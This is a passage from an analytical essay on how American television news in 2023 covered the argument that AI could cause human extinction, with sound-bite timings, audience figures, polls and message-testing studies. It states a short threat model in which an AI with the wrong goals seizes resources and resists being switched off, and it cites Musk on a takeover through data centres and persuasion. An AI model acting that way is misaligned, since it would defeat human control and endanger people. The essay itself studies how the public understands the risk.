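All of these figures come from election news, and nobody seems to have timed sound bites in stories about AI. An AI researcher might get more time than a candidate because the subject is unfamiliar, or less, as voters do, because viewers have never heard of the speaker.

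Hallin thought that longer clips at least let people "grasp the sense of an argument", though he did not want to return to the coverage of 1968, when viewers once heard Nixon ramble for 43 seconds about his Aunt Olive. Clip length matters more for an argument with five steps than for a promise about taxes.

### The argument in 41 words

Roll Call counts 10,165 words in the 3,381-second White House briefing, which is almost exactly three words a second, or 180 a minute. The *60 Minutes* report was slower, at about 138 words a minute, partly because the talking paused for footage of robots. At the briefing's rate, a nine-second sound bite has room for 27 words.

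Here is about as short a version of the extinction argument as one can write without dropping a step:

> People can build AI smarter than themselves, but nobody can reliably control its goals. With the wrong goals, it would have reason to grab resources and resist being switched off, and it could win. Rival companies may build it anyway, and everyone could die.

At three words per second, its 41 words take 13.7 seconds to say. An editor who cut it off after nine seconds would stop at "resist being", so viewers would not hear that the AI could win, that companies might build it anyway, or that anyone could die.

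| Slot | Seconds | Words at three a second | Times the 41 words fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sound bite, 1988 | 9 | 27 | 0.7 |
| Peter Doocy's extinction question | 21 | 63 | 1.5 |
| Average sound bite, 1968 | 43 | 129 | 3.1 |
| ABC's short version | 276 | 828 | 20 |

Laughter took up some of Doocy's 21 seconds, so he used 47 of the 63 words, six more than the entire argument.

The 41 words would persuade hardly anyone, since they consist of five assertions, none supported by a reason, and a conclusion. For the third step, a speaker might add: "Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. A machine told to cure cancer can't do it if someone pulls the plug, so it has reason to stop them." That is 33 words, or 11 seconds, which is already too long for a modern sound bite. If the other four reasons are the same length, the argument grows to 41 + (5 × 33) = 206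 words and takes 69 seconds. A sceptic's reply of 33 words to each step brings the total to 371 words, or just over two minutes.

Two minutes is the full length of a typical evening news package, but less than half of the 4:36 version that Good Morning America posted. The calculation also suggests that the correspondent should explain the argument in a package. A guest may have 20 seconds total, split between two clips. A correspondent who speaks for a minute has 180 words, enough to state all five steps and give reasons for four of them.

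### Which steps each item contained

In the table below, a step counts as stated if anyone asserted it on air, even without giving a reason. A dagger (†) marks an entry based on an incomplete transcript or on news reports.

| Item | Time spent on AI | Speakers other than journalists | Steps stated | Objections heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, short version | 4:36 | Altman, perhaps Murati† | Unknown† | Unknown† |
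| ABC, long version | 21:21 | Two, both from OpenAI | First; part of the fifth | Engineers can disable the model; it waits for input; it cannot make plans |
| White House briefing | 2:31 | The press secretary | None, only the conclusion | None |
| *60 Minutes* | About 27 minutes | Six, all from Google | First and fifth; the second only as a question | AI is not sentient; people adapt quickly |
| Carlson and Musk | Part of two nights† | Musk | First and fourth; part of the fifth† | None reported† |

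Nobody in any of the four items seems to have stated the third step, that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist people. The items barely covered the second step either. On *60 Minutes*, Sundar Pichai asked how developers could align AI with human values, but he did not say that they lacked a reliable method, according to the CBS News transcript. In ABC's long version, Mira Murati came close to denying the second step when she said the technology's behaviour was "very contingent on what humans choose", at least for now (BYU's transcript does not name the speaker, but the context suggests it was her).

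Viewers therefore heard that AI would be powerful and that companies were competing to build it, but not why it might turn against anyone. Executives have little trouble saying that AI will be powerful, which makes their products sound impressive, or that companies are racing, which puts the blame on competitors. It is harder for them to explain why AI might turn against people, because they would have to admit that they may not be able to control what they sell.

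Musk had less reason to avoid that admission, because he was criticising other people's companies. The Daily Wire reported his complaint that Google was racing ahead without seeming to understand the need for safety. That complaint is part of the fifth step. The Daily Upside quoted him as saying that a takeover would not be quite like *The Terminator*, "because the intelligence would be in data centers". This corrected the popular picture of killer robots and, along with his point about persuasion, gave viewers some idea of how the fourth step might work. A complete transcript could contain the third step, but that seems unlikely, because many outlets searched the interview for its most alarming lines and none quoted such a passage.

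### Did the programmes run out of time?

The longer items contained only slightly more of the argument than the shorter ones, which suggests that time was not the main problem. The briefing was the shortest and had none of the steps, while the CBS report was ten times as long and stated two. Four items are too few to establish a trend, but the missing steps would have taken very little time. At CBS's slower speaking rate, the 41 words take about 18 seconds, or 1% of the report. Pelley used 31 words at the end for a joke about the programme being "100% human content".

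Lack of time is most plausible as an explanation for ABC's short version, which runs 4:36, less than a quarter of the length of the long one. But it would be a weak reason to omit Altman's most relevant answer, that he would slow AI down. His 28-word answer took about seven seconds, which is short even for a modern sound bite, or 13 seconds with Rebecca Jarvis's question about a 5% chance of the end of the world. The exchange may be in the short version, but it is missing from Good Morning America's article, which is more than a thousand words long.

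The journalists' questions explain more than segment length does about why the argument was cut down. Jarvis asked whether AI could plan people's destruction but not why it would, Pelley asked about consciousness, and Doocy asked whether everyone dying sounded good. A yes-or-no question invites a short answer, like the "Yeah, absolutely" that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted from Musk.

Musk told Carlson how AI could do harm, by manipulating public opinion, only after Carlson asked him to be more specific. When David Faber of CNBC asked him about the odds, Musk spoke for long enough to make the whole argument twice, but he did not explain how AI could do harm, and Faber had not asked him to.

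Even when asked a good question, some people preferred to talk about something else. When Jarvis asked Altman for the worst possible outcome, Altman spoke without interruption for 22 seconds. He used 61 words, 50 percent more than the argument needs, but talked about more immediate dangers. He had a product to promote, as did Google's executives and Musk, and Karine Jean-Pierre wanted to get to the next question.

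But some guests who plainly wanted to warn people also left out the third step. Musk left it out of an interview that ran over two nights, though the interview also covered Twitter. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Tosses Out Wild, Unsubstantiated Claim During Tucker Carlson Interview* describes a trailer about government access to private messages. Connor Leahy left the step out on Christiane Amanpour's 55-minute programme in July. Perhaps people who have believed the argument for years forget that this step needs explaining. Both men compared AI to a more intelligent species of ape, which makes it easy to imagine humans losing but assumes the two sides are in conflict.

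The causes differed from item to item. CBS had time to explain the danger but chose interviewees who had no reason to do so. ABC asked about catastrophe but got little explanation from a guest who was launching a product. At the briefing, a better question would have fit into the same 21 seconds. Carlson had a willing guest but did not ask him why an AI would oppose people.

Limited airtime may still have had an indirect effect. Hallin argued that short sound bites encourage politicians to speak in one-liners, because that is what producers air. Michael Dukakis complained after losing the 1988 election that anything a candidate needed more than ten seconds to say "wasn't heard because it wasn't aired". Chief executives also learn to speak in one-liners. A guest who expects to get nine seconds on the evening news has good reason to prepare a phrase such as "a little bit scared" rather than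 a five-step argument, even for an interview that turns out to last much longer.

### Where a curious viewer could go next

A short news item can be useful without containing the argument if it makes people curious and tells them where to find more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay was on *TIME*'s website when Doocy asked his question, and Joseph Carlsmith's much longer report had been available for two years. Giving an author and a title would have taken at most ten extra words.

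None of the four items gave both. Doocy named only Yudkowsky's institute. The only books recommended on *60 Minutes* were five nonexistent titles that Bard had generated. Musk directed people to a chatbot that did not exist yet.

ABC did best because it put its longer video on the same page as its article, but even that video does not explain why an AI might resist its developers. The article is detailed, but its notice about *World News Tonight* directed readers to a broadcast that was probably much shorter.

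There seems to be no published evidence that any of the four items led many people to a fuller account. The page for ABC's long video, posted by Good Morning America, gives no viewing figures, and neither *TIME* nor anyone else appears to have released figures for visits to Yudkowsky's essay after the briefing. A rise in visits that day would be hard to attribute to the briefing, because the essay was one day old and people were already sharing it. Hourly figures might show whether readers arrived just after Doocy spoke or after Fox News published Yudkowsky's name.

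## What is known about the effect on viewers

Roughly three to eight million people watched each of the programmes on ABC, CBS and Fox News, but nobody seems to have measured how the broadcasts affected their opinions. Two weeks before CBS showed its report, nearly half of Americans already told pollsters they were worried about AI ending the human race. The best experiment on extinction stories used written headlines rather than broadcasts.

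### How many people watched

*World News Tonight* averaged just over eight million viewers in the week of the Altman interview, according to Nielsen figures in Adweek (2023). The edition with the interview may have had more or fewer. *60 Minutes* had 7.376 million viewers on 16 April, the most for any prime-time programme that week, according to *CBS, '60 Minutes' again get most weekly television viewership* (Herbert, 2023). The second night of Carlson's interview with Musk had 3.223 million viewers, his highest figure of the week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tucker Carlson's final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games* (2023). The first night had between that and his lowest figure of the week, 2.646 million.

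AI does not appear to have drawn extra viewers. The next edition of *60 Minutes*, which had nothing on AI, drew 7.414 million viewers. Adweek reported that Carlson had averaged 3.39 million in the week before the Musk interview, slightly more than he drew on either night of it. Most people were probably watching out of habit. That gives television one advantage over an essay in *TIME*, since it reaches people who have not gone looking for the subject.

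There seem to be no audience figures for the White House briefing or the clip of Doocy's question. Twitter view counts would be a poor substitute. Mediaite's *Fox News Debate Viewership Blew Tucker’s Trump Interview Out of the Water* reports that in August 2023 the site listed 253 million "views" for Carlson's later interview with Donald Trump. MediaPost's *GOP Debate Draws 12.8M Viewers, Trump/Carlson X Interview Video Views Under 15M* gives a much smaller number for people who played the video.

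The television audience was also old. Of the eight million people watching *World News Tonight*, 1.24 million were between 25 and 54. Fox News (2023) counted 421,000 people in that age group among Carlson's 3.3 million viewers in March. Most of the other viewers of both programs were presumably over 54.

### What Americans told pollsters that spring

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. The poll came after ABC aired the Altman interview and Doocy asked his question, but before the CBS and Carlson items aired.

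People on social media complained that an earlier question had influenced respondents by mentioning the pause letter and its warning of "profound risks". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the lead-in and added the answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. The total was again 46%.

AI came fifth of the nine possible causes of extinction in that poll. Two thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, two thirds about world war, and just over half each about pandemics and climate change. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI ending it. YouGov attributed this to a known error of reasoning, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that includes it. AI researchers' estimates had also risen when a question mentioned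 losing control of AI. Some of the concern about AI in the poll may therefore be a reaction to the question, and a vivid television report might have a similar effect.

Sixty per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over (30%). Concern was also higher among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%). The most worried Americans were therefore the least likely to watch the evening news, so television was probably not the main source of the fear. It could still have affected the people who did watch.

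Fox News had a good opportunity to measure the effect on viewers, because its pollsters interviewed 1,004 registered voters from 21 to 24 April, starting three days after the second half of the Musk interview. They asked about familiarity with AI, whether AI was good or bad for society, and regulation, but the network's report of the results (Fox News, 2023) mentions no question about extinction. The share of voters who called AI bad for society was eight points higher than the share who called it good. In May, the network asked voters an open-ended question about their main reactions to AI. Fox News reported that the most common response, at 16%, was that they were afraid of it or thought it dangerous.

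The best-known figure of the spring comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, taken from 9 to 15 May, in which 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The Reuters story, reprinted as Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), does not quote the question. It variously describes the 61% as believing that AI could threaten "civilisation", "humankind" and "the future of humanity", which are different claims. The story also says that some respondents chose "strongly agree", so Ipsos probably asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. The figures therefore do not show that fear of extinction rose from 46% in April to 61% in May.

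Support for a pause in AI development varied just as much with the method. YouGov found 69% in favour of a six-month pause in its first poll, and between 57% and 61% in its second, which tried three wordings on randomly chosen groups. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults on 14 April using a question that gave both sides' arguments, and found 51% in favour. The results differed by up to 18 points within two weeks, before either the *60 Minutes* report on Google or the Musk interview had aired.

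### Why the polls cannot isolate television

If nobody watched more than one of the three programmes, their combined audience was about 18.6 million, or roughly 7% of American adults. If one in ten of those viewers became newly worried about extinction, a very large effect for a single programme, national concern would rise by 0.7 percentage points. That is smaller than the margin of error in YouGov's second poll (about three points) and the Reuters/Ipsos poll (about two), and even the poll of 20,810 people could barely have detected it. Clips and follow-up articles would have added to the programmes' reach by an unknown amount.

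Even a bigger change would have been hard to attribute to television, because anyone who saw AI on television that spring was probably reading about it too. The pause letter appeared two days before Fox News's website published an article about the briefing, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for themselves. Columbia Journalism Review dates the surge in online stories about ChatGPT to January and February 2023, about when television coverage took off.

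The timing of the polls also makes it hard to measure the coverage's effect on viewers. According to its published results, YouGov asked its extinction question in April and did not ask it again until 20 November. By then Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, Altman had testified to the Senate and hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction. YouGov found 43% of 1,989 adults concerned, three points fewer than in April.

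British opinion offers a rough comparison, since few people in Britain would have watched these programmes. In 2023, after six years of asking the question, YouGov recorded a ten-point rise in the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival. American television can hardly have caused that rise, but British news outlets reported the same warnings, so it doesn't show whether news coverage in general affected opinion.

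A pollster trying to isolate the effect of television would have had to question the same people before and after a broadcast and ask which of them had seen it. Even then, viewers might have differed from non-viewers in other ways that affected their answers.

### The trend to 2026

YouGov's question gives the best trend because its wording has hardly changed.

| Date of poll | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
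|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). Concern fell by ten points in the year and a half after the spring broadcasts, although AI was in the news almost constantly. If the broadcasts did frighten people, the effect does not seem to have lasted.

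Concern has since risen again, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Fox News carried two of the four spring items, yet conservatives are about as worried as they were then. President Trump was calling the danger a hoax in September 2026, which may partly explain the rise among liberals, because people often move away from a position taken by a politician they dislike.

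Other polls in September 2026 used looser wording, followed a run of resignations and warnings from AI companies, and found even more concern. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) may describe the same survey. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

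Worry about extinction has not made AI a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, because a voter who is short of money can care about AI and still list prices and jobs first. But people who truly expected AI to kill them would surely rank it higher, so many of the 27% may be agreeing with a claim they have heard but not thought much about.

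General unease about AI followed a different course. The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It rose 13 points among adults under 30 and 16 points among those 65 and over. If television news had been the main cause, the difference between those increases would probably have been larger. The older group was also the most uneasy about AI in daily life, though YouGov had found it the least worried about extinction, so one concern can't be used to measure the other.

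### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the criticism that stories about extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the content they read.

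Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
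| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance, given the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would appear to be confirmed by chance alone.

Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Only one result, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, supports the claim that existential risk crowds out concern about present harms. That result narrowly missed the adjusted threshold for statistical significance, but it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought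 AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that making people afraid of future dangers makes them care less about present ones. It is weaker evidence against the version that critics such as Emily Bender care about most. Participants could rate every danger highly, but legislators have limited time and news programmes have limited airtime, so extinction stories could displace stories about biased software even if every viewer still cared about bias. The experiment also measured opinions straight after people read the headlines. By 2024 most participants must have already met the extinction claim, so five more headlines may have had less effect than the first ones did in 2023.

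The main measure, the "capability" question, also mixes what AI will do with what it could do, because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after Study 1 and added the separate questions on likelihood and impact.

Campaigners have been more interested in whether warnings make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and other organisations that work on public engagement, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. They conclude from their message testing that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Their argument about mobilisation fits Jain's poll, in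 which many voters accepted the extinction claim but few made it a priority. It is also compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a headline can change someone's beliefs without giving them a reason to act.

None of these studies showed people a news video or varied who delivered the warning. The messenger could matter a great deal, because the guests of spring 2023 were mostly executives, and 74% of Americans said in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Viewers might give less weight to a warning from an executive they distrust, or more if they thought that someone like Altman had no reason to exaggerate the dangers of his own product.

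### Does more coverage make people care more?

Political scientists have a theory, called agenda-setting, that news affects which issues people consider important more than it affects their opinions on those issues. On this theory, the spring broadcasts could have made AI seem important even if they changed nobody's estimate of the danger.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to Sweden. They read 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, and coded whether each argued mainly about short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. They did not measure public concern. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, so the arrival of ChatGPT did not turn the Swedish debate towards extinction.

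Bruinsma and colleagues base their account of the effect on the public on earlier research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that Swedes came to see heavily covered issues as more important, but not issues that got little coverage. If Americans respond in the same way, a handful of broadcasts would have done little to make viewers see extinction as more important, and it was a minor theme even in written coverage of AI. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite Bennett and Iyengar's argument that American audiences now choose outlets that suit their existing views, which would make it harder for any one network to set a national agenda.

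### Text, television and neither

There is solid evidence that headlines about existential risk make readers think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least for a few minutes, but no consistent evidence that they make readers care less about present harms. There is no comparable evidence for television coverage of AI. The nearest experiments used mock debates about vaccines. The Toronto debate on AI shifted its audience's views by only three points and had no control group. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and tweets but left out television and did not test how audiences responded.

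No published study in either medium has tested whether the effect lasts for months, or whether audiences react differently when they hear why an AI might resist people as well as the claim that everyone could die. It is also unknown whether laughter like that in the White House briefing room makes viewers dismiss a warning. These experiments would be fairly cheap. ABC's short and long versions of the Altman interview are both online, so a researcher could randomly assign people to watch one, the other or neither, then question them again a month later.
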